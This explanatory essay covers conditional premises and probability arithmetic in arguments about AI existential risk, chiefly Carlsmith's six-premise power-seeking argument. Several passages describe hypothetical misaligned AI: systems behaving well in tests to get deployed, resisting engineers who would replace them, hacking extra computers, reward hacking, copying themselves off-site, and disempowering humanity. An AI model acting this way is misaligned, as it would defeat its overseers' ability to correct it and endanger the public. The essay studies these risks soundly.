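# Conditional premises in arguments about AI risk

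## What is a conditional premise, and why do arguments about AI risk need them?

Some researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Most of their arguments are chains of claims about systems that did not exist at the time of writing: that developers will build very capable AI, that this AI will pursue goals, that its goals will clash with what people want, and that nobody will correct the problem in time. A claim in such a chain is a conditional premise if the reader is meant to judge it assuming that the earlier claims are true.

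Someone might claim that engineers could regain control of a country's power grid from an AI system that had begun to ignore their instructions. To judge this claim, we have to suppose that the country has put an AI system in charge of the grid and that the system has stopped obeying. If people run the grid, there is no control to regain. A person who finds both suppositions far-fetched can still make them for the sake of argument and judge whether the engineers could regain control.

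### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0% (certain it is false) to 100% (certain it is true). Suppose a forecaster gives credences to two claims about a country's power grid. Claim A is that the country will hand control of the grid to an AI system by 2040. Claim B is that a blackout of a week or more will hit the country during the 2040s. The forecaster pictures 1,000 equally likely futures. In 400 of them, an AI system is given control of the grid, and 120 of those 400 include a long blackout. People keep control in the other 600, and 60 of those include a long blackout caused by storms and worn-out equipment.

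| Credence | Futures that count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B: there is a long blackout | 180 of 1,000 | 18% |
| B given A: there is a long blackout, supposing that AI runs the grid | 120 of 400 | 30% |
| A and B: AI runs the grid and there is a long blackout | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |

One forecaster can hold all three credences without contradiction. A headline that gave 30% as the chance of a long blackout would leave out the 600 futures in which people keep control, and would overstate the forecaster's estimate of 18%.

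The 12% comes from a multiplication. An AI system takes over in 40% of the futures, a long blackout follows in 30% of those, and 30% of 40% is 12%. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

This is the chain rule, which Thomas Bayes stated in 1763 and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, made a basic law for degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a survey of theories of the word "if", illustrates Ramsey's version with a student who is about 50% certain that a test will be on conditionals and about 80% certain of passing if it is. The student should be about 40% certain that both will happen.

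Longer chains work the same way. Let C be the claim that the operators fail to take the grid back after the blackout, and let the forecaster give it 50%, supposing A and B. The credence in all three claims is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. Each later number is already conditional on the earlier claims, so the claims need not be independent. Multiplying the plain credences in A and B would give 40% times 18%, or about 7%, instead of the correct 12%, because the 18% averages in all the futures where people run the grid.

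Each later premise also has to assume everything before it, not just the previous step. An example from the philosopher Ernest Adams shows why. It may be very likely that if Brown dies before the election, Jones will win, and very likely that if Jones wins, Brown will resign straight afterwards. It does not follow that if Brown dies before the election, Brown will resign after it, because the claim about resigning assumes that Brown is alive. The same problem can arise in an argument about AI. Most companies would probably withdraw a product if they found a dangerous fault in it, but this prediction looks weaker if we have already assumed, earlier in the argument, that the product earns a fortune and that rivals will sell it if the company does not.

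### Accepting an "if" without predicting the "then"

People often accept a conditional, "if A, then B", while doubting A. Someone whose partner is leaving on a trip may think they probably won't need to get in touch, and still be sure that they will need a phone number if they do. Ramsey described the mental step involved as adding A hypothetically to what you know and deciding on that basis how strongly you believe B. Doubting A doesn't affect the answer, because you are comparing only futures in which A holds.

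Introductory logic courses teach a different "if", on which "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. For uncertain events this reading gives strange results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker is 90% certain that Sue will get no job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that Sue would decline one. On the textbook reading, "if Sue gets an offer, Sue will decline it" comes out 91% likely: 90% for no offer, plus 1% for an offer that Sue declines. The speaker plainly does not believe anything of the kind. In the same way, a person who doubts that anyone will build superhuman AI has not thereby agreed that such AI would be dangerous, or that it would be safe. (Someone who is completely certain that A is false has no credence in B given A at all, since working it out would mean dividing by zero.)

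People can just as easily accept a conditional and then forget its first half. In *If and Then*, a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) objected to statements that begin with a possible development and end with a consequence that demands attention now, as if the development were inevitable. Nordmann accepted that if medicine could ever conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder, but objected to telling those who doubt the research today that they are complicit in murder, however remote its success may be. Nordmann would rather people examine the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true, as they do when someone warns that global warming could submerge the Netherlands.

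In the grid example, the mistake is to report 30% when the answer is 12%. An argument about AI avoids this mistake if it gives an explicit credence for its first premise, although that credence may be a poor estimate. Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that remote futures draw it away from technologies already in development. No calculation of probabilities answers this objection.

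### Why claims about future AI come in chains

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails by running a thousand pumps, but nobody can test a kind of AI system that hasn't been built yet. What tests on existing systems show about later ones depends on assumptions about how similar the two will be. Some questions about AI risk also depend on the answers to others. It makes sense to ask whether a system's goals are bad only if it has goals, and whether people could contain a system with bad goals only if such a system exists.

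In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) sets out the argument in three steps before looking for weaknesses in it. If developers build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

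Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system chooses actions because they serve an objective. Grace describes something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Companies may want a mild form of goal-directedness, while only an extreme form makes most goals deadly. If the first step of the argument is true of the mild form and the second only of the extreme form, the two steps cannot be combined into one argument.

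Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one source of misalignment with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as power. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Many authors therefore expect even a harmless-sounding mismatch to set a capable system against the people who try to correct it.

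Another question is whether AI could take control of the future at all. It might do so gradually, by accumulating resources, or quickly, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

The bad future at the end of the chain is usually an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely follows this definition. Swoboda and colleagues instead propose defining existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also count near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control and allow people considerable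 freedom in their private lives. A stricter definition lowers the probability of the final step, so two authors can publish different probabilities while expecting the same events.

None of the three steps in Grace's outline is a claim that anyone will build superhuman AI. Suppose two readers both give each step a 90% probability, assuming that such systems exist and the earlier steps hold. One reader thinks the systems are 10% likely to exist by some date, so the probability of a bad future by this route is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7%. The other thinks they are 80% likely to exist by then, which gives about 58%. The readers agree about how dangerous the systems would be and disagree only about how likely they are to exist by that date. If developers then built the systems, and the readers learned nothing else from the event, both would arrive at about 73%.

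Carlsmith shows this dependence in his notation, marking each of his six premises except the first with a bar and the numbers of the premises it assumes. Most people who argue about AI are less explicit. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI risk, typically found 4 to 7 premises behind a conclusion, with a median of 5. For 76% of conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated. The researchers supplied the missing premises themselves, assuming that the speaker's argument was coherent, so that percentage depends partly on their interpretation. It still suggests that much of the disagreement may be about claims that nobody has stated.

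Writing out an argument's premises may not capture why people accept its conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical argument for "AGI ruin", with premises and a conclusion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do.) *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replied that people who expect ruin base that view on many lines of evidence, which differ from person to person, and that a neat deduction is useful mainly for organising the discussion. If that is right, refuting one premise defeats the written argument but may not affect a believer's actual reasons for expecting ruin.

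### Premises the conclusion needs, and premises that help

How much a false premise weakens an argument depends on the premise's role. If a premise is necessary, the conclusion does not follow without it. A supporting premise makes the conclusion more likely, but the conclusion could be true without it.

Authors disagree about the role of recursive self-improvement. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people, who then find it virtually impossible to regain control. Carlsmith does not treat a sudden leap in capabilities as essential, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that even systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity.

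To use invented numbers, suppose we think rapid self-improvement has a 30% chance of happening, and that a catastrophe has a 20% chance if it does. If a catastrophe requires self-improvement, our overall credence in catastrophe is 30% of 20%, or 6%, and evidence that rules out self-improvement lowers it to zero. But if a catastrophe still has a 5% chance without self-improvement, the other 70% of futures add 3.5 percentage points, for a total of 9.5%, and ruling out self-improvement only lowers our credence to 5%.

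A premise may also be necessary to one argument and irrelevant to another with the same conclusion. Grace's outline depends on the premise that advanced AI will be goal-directed. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument that does not need this premise: there appear to be non-AI technologies that would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and AI will markedly speed up their development and widen access to them. AI tools with no goals could have that effect. Showing that advanced AI will not be goal-directed would therefore answer Grace's argument but not the one about dangerous technologies.

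Even a single careful argument may include premises that aren't necessary for the event it describes. One of Carlsmith's premises is that there will be strong incentives to build the systems in question, but Carlsmith points out that developers might build them simply out of scientific curiosity, and a catastrophe could still follow. The product of the six credences covers only the futures in which all six premises hold.

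An argument is conjunctive if the outcome requires all of several conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of the first and the work of the AI researcher Nate Soares as an example of the second, and describes both as simplifications. A real disaster might follow from two conditions together, or from a third alone.

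## What does a risk argument with explicit premises look like?

Carlsmith's conjunctive argument is useful to work through because he put a number on every premise and explained most of those numbers. He wrote it in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then. The reasoning does not depend on the date, but a later date would raise the numbers.

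### Which AI systems the argument is about

Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware). An APS system has advanced capabilities, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning, meaning it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware, meaning this model is accurate enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

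AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model qualify, because the model may not be choosing its words to achieve anything. But several systems that don't qualify individually can together form one that does. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with one program to propose plans, another to predict earnings, another to check whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another to divide the plan into tasks.

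He deliberately set this bar lower than human-level AI or superintelligence. That makes an APS system easier to build, but it also means that some APS systems would pose little threat, which should lower our credence in the later premises.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. If a program that runs an electrical grid sends electricity to only one of two towns during a storm because of a flaw in its objectives, it is misaligned but not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers or resisted the engineers who came to replace it. Carlsmith concentrates on misaligned power-seeking because people can more easily contain a harmful system that isn't trying to stop them.

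### The six premises

Carlsmith gave 65% to the first premise, that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. He spent little time on this number and relied on forecasts available in 2021. Ajeya Cotra's model gave a probability of more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The main doubt is whether anyone can forecast such things. In a 2017 survey, AI experts were asked how likely it was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. Their median answer was more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The same experts gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by that year, although the two outcomes sound much alike.

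The next premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems (80%). Running a company or a research programme seems to require planning and an understanding of how the world works. Developers might also find that training a general-purpose planner is the cheapest way to automate many tasks, or that planning emerges in sophisticated systems whether they want it or not. Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. In his sense of the word, if people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. His main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. People are often wrong about which abilities a task requires. For example, they might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 drove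 with little such understanding.

Premise 3 (40%) is that building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. One reason is that developers often have to reward something that only roughly matches what they want. When researchers rewarded a program for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect reward may produce the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and the error will show only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. A strategically aware system with bad objectives might also behave well during tests so that its developers deploy it.

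Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and penalise visible power-seeking during training. Deception also succeeds only if the system cares about what happens after deployment and nobody catches it. He found this weaker requirement much harder to judge, so he put his estimate no higher than 40%.

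Premise 4 (65%) is that some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If the earlier premises are true, unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones, and many people want to use them. Carlsmith compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines in exchange for food. During a pandemic, somebody would use the chimpanzees, and those who refused out of caution would fall behind their competitors. Against the premise, smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

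Premise 5 is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gave it 40%, since a trillion dollars of damage is still far from a loss of control over the world. AI systems seeking power would need computers, money and secrecy, and people would be fighting back with AI systems of their own. People have also pulled back from technologies that alarmed them, as when accidents led some countries to cut their use of nuclear power and ethical objections held back human cloning. But people don't always solve the problems they recognise. Scientists began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, and emissions remained a serious problem decades later. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts people would detect.

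The last premise is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Someone might deny this if they expect the AI systems to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to share the same values, or because the systems would themselves be conscious and happy. Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems would converge on good values merely because those values are right. He thinks it may eventually be right for humans to share power with AI, but he objects to AI systems forcing that outcome on people who never chose it.

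### From six credences to about 5%

Each credence assumes that the premises above it are true, so the chain rule allows us to multiply them.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
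| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Given the same credences, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8% if APS systems became feasible before 2070 and he learned nothing else. If the first four premises all came true, it would be 38%.

Other people can put in their own numbers and see where they disagree. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did this without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He then decided that his credence in premise 4 had been too low and raised his total to about 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter, he attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5% mainly to his greater optimism about remedies. Someone who saw only the two totals could not tell that the two men disagreed about remedies.

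Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. When he used low or high credences for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. The credences don't have to be extreme to produce so wide a range, because six credences of 46% multiply to about 1% and six of 86% multiply to about 40%.

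He also tried a version with only three premises: APS systems will be feasible by 2070 (65%), safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and deployed unsafe systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). The probabilities again multiply to about 5%.

The middle premise has the same content as premise 3 of the longer argument, but it gets 35% instead of 40% because it doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith's numbers imply a credence of 15% in that case. He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80% if APS systems are feasible, and 80% of 40% is 32%. The other 20% of futures must contribute the remaining 3 percentage points, and 3 is 15% of 20.

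The two versions are slightly inconsistent. If all six premises are true, the three are too, so the shorter version should give at least as high a probability. Before rounding, it gives 4.6%, while the longer one gives 5.1%. The discrepancy comes from the shorter version's final credence of 20%, which replaces three credences that multiply to about 25%. A gap this small hardly matters beside a range of 1% to 40%, but it shows how difficult it is to keep conditional credences consistent, even for someone who is trying.

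Carlsmith then reworded both versions so that each premise describes a way of avoiding the catastrophe. In the short version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070. If they are, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that unsafe systems won't disempower humanity. Any one of these premises is enough to avoid the catastrophe, so their contributions add up to about 95% (35% + 42% + 18%). The six-step version also gives about 95%. Carlsmith doubted that these checks did much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

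### Three warnings, and a lower bound

He gave three warnings about estimates built from many steps. First, people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. To judge premise 5, for example, we have to picture a world that has already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Someone still thinking of today's world may overestimate how well the damaged world would cope. Second, if people are reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything, every added premise will tend to lower the product. Third, the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false. Using fewer premises doesn't necessarily help, because one broad premise can hide several conditions that must all be true.

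Carlsmith calls the 5% product a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. For example, an unsafe system that nobody found attractive to deploy might escape from a laboratory, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, giving 6% or 7%, but admits that the size of the addition is unprincipled. If some of the six credences are too high, however, the real probability could be less than 5%.

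The addition covers only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking, so it leaves out, for example, futures in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the power-seeking argument as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI.

Carlsmith also had two doubts that applied to the argument as a whole. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both when he chose his numbers, but could not say exactly how.

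### What the argument does not assume

Critics sometimes attack assumptions that Carlsmith never makes, such as that AI will improve itself very rapidly. He distinguishes five kinds of dramatic transition, among them recursive self-improvement and a sudden break with past trends, and says that serious risks could arise without any of them. Very fast progress would still make premises 4 and 5 more likely, because people would have less time to learn from early failures.

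The argument also doesn't require a single AI system to take over the world, because many systems could leave humans with no control even while competing with one another. Chimpanzees, for example, have no say in how humans run the world, even though no single person or government rules it.

Some authors model advanced AI as a maximiser of expected utility, which always picks the action with the best average score on a fixed scale of values. Carlsmith's argument requires only that an AI system plan enough like a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco that we can predict its behaviour from its objectives. Those objectives can be complicated or short-term, and they can vary with circumstances. Showing that real AI systems don't maximise anything would therefore not refute his argument.

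As with goal-directedness in Grace's outline, an author using this looser notion might slip from a weak sense of "planning" in one premise to a stronger one in another. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and names this part of the argument as one of the places where its concepts are most likely to mislead.

### How the choice of premises changes the target

Suppose a critic shows that companies will have no strong incentive to build APS systems because specialised tools are just as good. Premise 2 is then false, and the product of the six credences falls to zero. The three-premise version does not mention incentives, so the same finding would only lower the credence in its second premise from 35% to the 15% calculated above. If the other credences stayed the same, the product would be about 2%. To bring it to zero, the critic would also have to show that no one would build and deploy such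 systems without strong incentives.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar 2023) divides the argument into four steps: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk; some capable systems will develop misaligned goals; some of those will seek power; and their power-seeking will lead to an existential catastrophe. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this one does not compare safe systems with unsafe ones. A critic can object to Carlsmith that safe systems will be about as easy to build as unsafe ones, but that would not refute Hadshar's second step, which requires only that some systems develop misaligned goals. The critic would do better to attack the last step and argue that a few misaligned systems could not disempower humanity.

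The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes five core claims in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, including that AIs with long-term goals "may be inclined to seek power" and that they "could" succeed in disempowering humanity. Claims worded this way are easier to defend than a credence of 65%, but we can't multiply them. Evidence that AI systems rarely seek power would lower Carlsmith's estimate, but it wouldn't contradict the claim that they may be inclined to.

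An argument can also omit a forecast, as Grace's outline does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out an argument with three premises: agents tend to seek power by default, developers would have difficulty removing this tendency before deployment, and superhuman agents with the tendency could do catastrophic harm. The conclusion is that creating such agents would be catastrophically risky.

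Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sorts critics by the premise they reject. Some doubt that the technology will be feasible by 2070, some doubt that the worst kinds of disempowerment will happen, and some deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, perhaps because wiser beings would replace us. Thorstad instead disputes instrumental convergence, which the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both rely on. An objection that halved our credence in one of these premises would lower the product from 5.1% to 2.6%, and one that halved our credence in both would lower it to 1.3%.

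Thorstad takes the six premises from a newer version of Carlsmith's argument, a chapter that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). (Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.) The chapter is less than half as long as the original report but keeps the six premises, the 2070 date and the definition of misaligned behaviour. However, it gives an overall estimate of more than 10%, in line with an update Carlsmith made in 2022.

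It also keeps the conditional form of the premises, which Thorstad drops when restating them. Carlsmith's credences don't apply to the restated premises. He gave a 65% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, assuming premises 1 to 3 were true. Without that assumption, his numbers imply about 14%, plus whatever chance he would give to such damage in futures where premise 2 or 3 is false.

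## How does uncertainty combine across premises?

Thorstad's restatement of Carlsmith's premises raises a general problem. When premises are no longer conditional, we can't calculate how likely they are to all be true from our credence in each one alone. We also need to know whether they tend to be true together.

### How far dependence can move the answer

Suppose six premises are each 90% likely when judged separately. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, each premise is false in 100. If all six are false in the same 100 futures, they are all true in the other 900, so the conjunction is 90% likely. If no two are ever false together, at least one is false in 600 futures, so the conjunction is only 40% likely. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no bearing on the truth of the others, the probability of the conjunction is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

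A conjunction can't be more likely than its least likely premise, or less likely than 100% minus the sum of the premises' chances of being false. Without information about how the premises depend on each other, we can't narrow the range further.

| Credence in each of six premises | Lowest possible for all six | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
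| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |

Some real cases lie at the bottom of the range. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, we can be 99.9% sure that any given ticket will lose, but certain that they won't all lose.

Ernest Adams proved a related result about valid arguments, those whose conclusion must be true if all the premises are. He defined a claim's uncertainty as the probability that it is false, and showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This is because at least one premise must be false in any future where the conclusion is false. If six premises each have an uncertainty of 10%, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 60%, so its probability is at least 40%, the figure in the table. If a valid argument has enough premises, a reader can find each one very likely and still reasonably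 doubt the conclusion.

Adams measured the uncertainty of "if A, then B" as one minus the probability of B given A, so his result also covers conditional premises. But it doesn't help with Carlsmith's argument, because the uncertainties of Carlsmith's six premises (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) add up to 215%, which makes the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability zero. The chain rule gives a single value, 5.1%, because conditional credences already account for dependence between the premises. For the same reason, six conditional credences of 90% give a joint probability of 53%, however closely the premises are related.

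Authors who mean to give conditional credences may write down unconditional ones instead, and multiplying these can give a very wrong answer when the premises share a common cause. Suppose there is an 80% chance that training methods fail to control what an AI system pursues. If they fail, each of six premises is 98% likely, and if they work, each is 58% likely. In either case, the premises are independent of each other. Each premise is then 90% likely overall, and multiplying the six credences gives 53%, but the chance that all six are true is 72%.

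In this example, the correct conditional credences rise from 90% for the first premise to 93% for the second given the first, and to 97% for the sixth given the other five. They rise because each true premise is further evidence that the training methods have failed. An author who believes in such a common cause but assigns 90% to each premise conditional on the earlier ones has made a mistake. Dependence can also mean that later credences should be lower, as when an early disaster frightens governments into preventing a later one.

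### Routes that bypass the premises

As Carlsmith acknowledged, a catastrophe could also happen without all of his premises. If C is the catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(C | all premises) × P(all premises) + P(C | not all premises) × P(not all premises)

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that an existential catastrophe has occurred, so P(C | all premises) is 100% and the first term equals his 5.1% estimate. The second term can't be negative, so he could call that figure a lower bound.

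The second term is easy to underrate because Carlsmith's estimates imply a 94.9% chance that at least one of his six premises is false. If catastrophe had a 5.4% chance of happening in those futures, they would add as much to the total risk as the futures in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points for them, which implies that their chance of catastrophe is about 1% or 2%.

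We can make this less of a guess by sorting futures by the first premise that fails. The shares of futures below follow from Carlsmith's credences. We invented the chances of catastrophe, which cover only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking.

| First premise to fail | Share of futures | Chance of catastrophe anyway | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 35.0% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
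| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 13.0% | 2% | 0.3 |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 31.2% | 3% | 0.9 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% | 5% | 0.4 |
| 5 or 6. Disempowerment, and its being a catastrophe | 8.4% | 0% | 0 |
| None | 5.1% | 100% | 5.1 |

The total is about 6.9%. Among futures where a premise fails, those where the third is the first to fail contribute the most, because they make up nearly a third of all futures. Even if safe systems are easy to build, somebody may build an unsafe one out of curiosity or because of a mistaken theory about safety. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe in these futures at 10%, instead of 3%, would get a total two percentage points higher. The fifth and sixth premises contribute nothing because if either is the first to fail, the power-seeking has, by definition, not led to an existential catastrophe.

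Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the total differently, separating existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual transfer of authority to AI systems that eventually becomes irreversible. They point out that leaving out the second group amounts to assuming its probability is zero. They give no numbers for either group because they think nobody yet has a calibrated way to estimate them.

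They also warn against judging a safety measure by one conditional probability alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 futures include a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in 80 of those. A new safeguard prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the permanent ones. Humanity recovers from 20 of the remaining 35, so the chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, drops from 80% to 57%. The safeguard would seem harmful to anyone who looked only at the recovery premise, even though it lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%.

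### An earlier dispute about dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have argued over the same arithmetic. Richard Swinburne defended the central doctrines of Christianity with a chain of claims, beginning with the existence of God. Alvin Plantinga objected that the probability shrinks as the claims accumulate. If five claims each have a probability of 80% given the ones before, for example, the probability that all five are true is about 33%. Swinburne explains in *Response to Plantinga’s Argument from “Dwindling Probabilities”* that Plantinga saw this as a major difficulty for any historical case for Christian doctrine.

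The philosopher Timothy McGrew replied that the evidence changes along the chain. According to a question-and-answer page from Biola University, historical evidence for a later claim can also support the earlier ones, so the whole conjunction can end up more probable than its first claim was initially. The page says Plantinga agreed but maintained that the objection applied to Swinburne's original formulation of the argument. Swinburne answered that he had always intended an argument of McGrew's kind. The exchange includes Plantinga's *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006) and a rejoinder, McGrew and McGrew's *On the historical argument* (2006).

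In a hypothetical case, there is a 20% chance that a company has secretly trained a very capable AI model (claim A) and, if it has, a 10% chance that the model has copied itself onto computers outside the company (claim B). The chance that both claims are true is 2%, or 20 in 1,000 scenarios. Investigators then find copies of an unknown model on hacked servers. They would find such copies in 18 of those 20 scenarios, and in 2 of the other 980, where A is false and someone else planted the copies. Given the discovery, the chance that both claims are true is 18 in 20, or 90%, which is higher than the 20% chance of A alone before the discovery.

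This breaks no rule of probability, because A is now 90% likely as well. But it would be a mistake to mix old and new credences. The discovery raises the probability of B given A to 100%, and multiplying this by the old 20% for A would give 20% instead of 90%. People could make the same mistake in arguments about AI. If a deployed system sought power on a large scale, that would be evidence for Carlsmith's fourth premise, but it would also show that such systems are feasible and that somebody had found a reason to build one. We would have to revise several of his 2021 credences at once.

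The bypassing term matters at some steps of the religious argument and not at others. Christian doctrine can't be true if there is no God, so nothing bypasses the first claim. But if one step were that a certain gospel was written early, that step could be false and the doctrine still true. We have to look at what each premise is about to see whether the conclusion depends on it. Lydia McGrew's *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018) objects more broadly that Thomas Crisp, who had tried to revive something like Plantinga's principle, evaluated a concrete argument without examining its concrete evidence. Counting the steps in an argument about AI also leaves out the evidence for them.

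### When the argument itself may be flawed

So far the reasoning has been sound and only the premises have been in doubt. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), considered the chance that the argument behind a probability is itself mistaken. They had in mind the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had offered arguments that the probability was extremely small. Ord and his co-authors replied with the formula from the last two sections, with the soundness of the argument in place of the premises:

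P(C) = P(C | sound) × P(sound) + P(C | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious flaw. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times higher than the argument's own estimate. The argument may well be right, but we can't be confident in a number that small unless we are nearly certain it contains no mistake.

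Ord and his co-authors distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, and in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this mistake. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software supplied data in imperial units and another expected metric ones, an error that better physics would not have prevented.

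The correction is proportionally smaller for an estimate like Carlsmith's. If his framework has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total falls from 5% to 4.2%. If the risk would instead be 25%, the total rises to 9%. Allowing for a flaw can move a middling estimate in either direction, but it can move an estimate very close to zero almost only upward. The formula would matter far more to someone who had multiplied the probabilities of many premises and arrived at one in a million.

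Carlsmith had already tried to account for the poor record of detailed forecasts, so a reader who applies this correction to his 5% may count the same doubt twice.

### Uncertainty about the credences themselves
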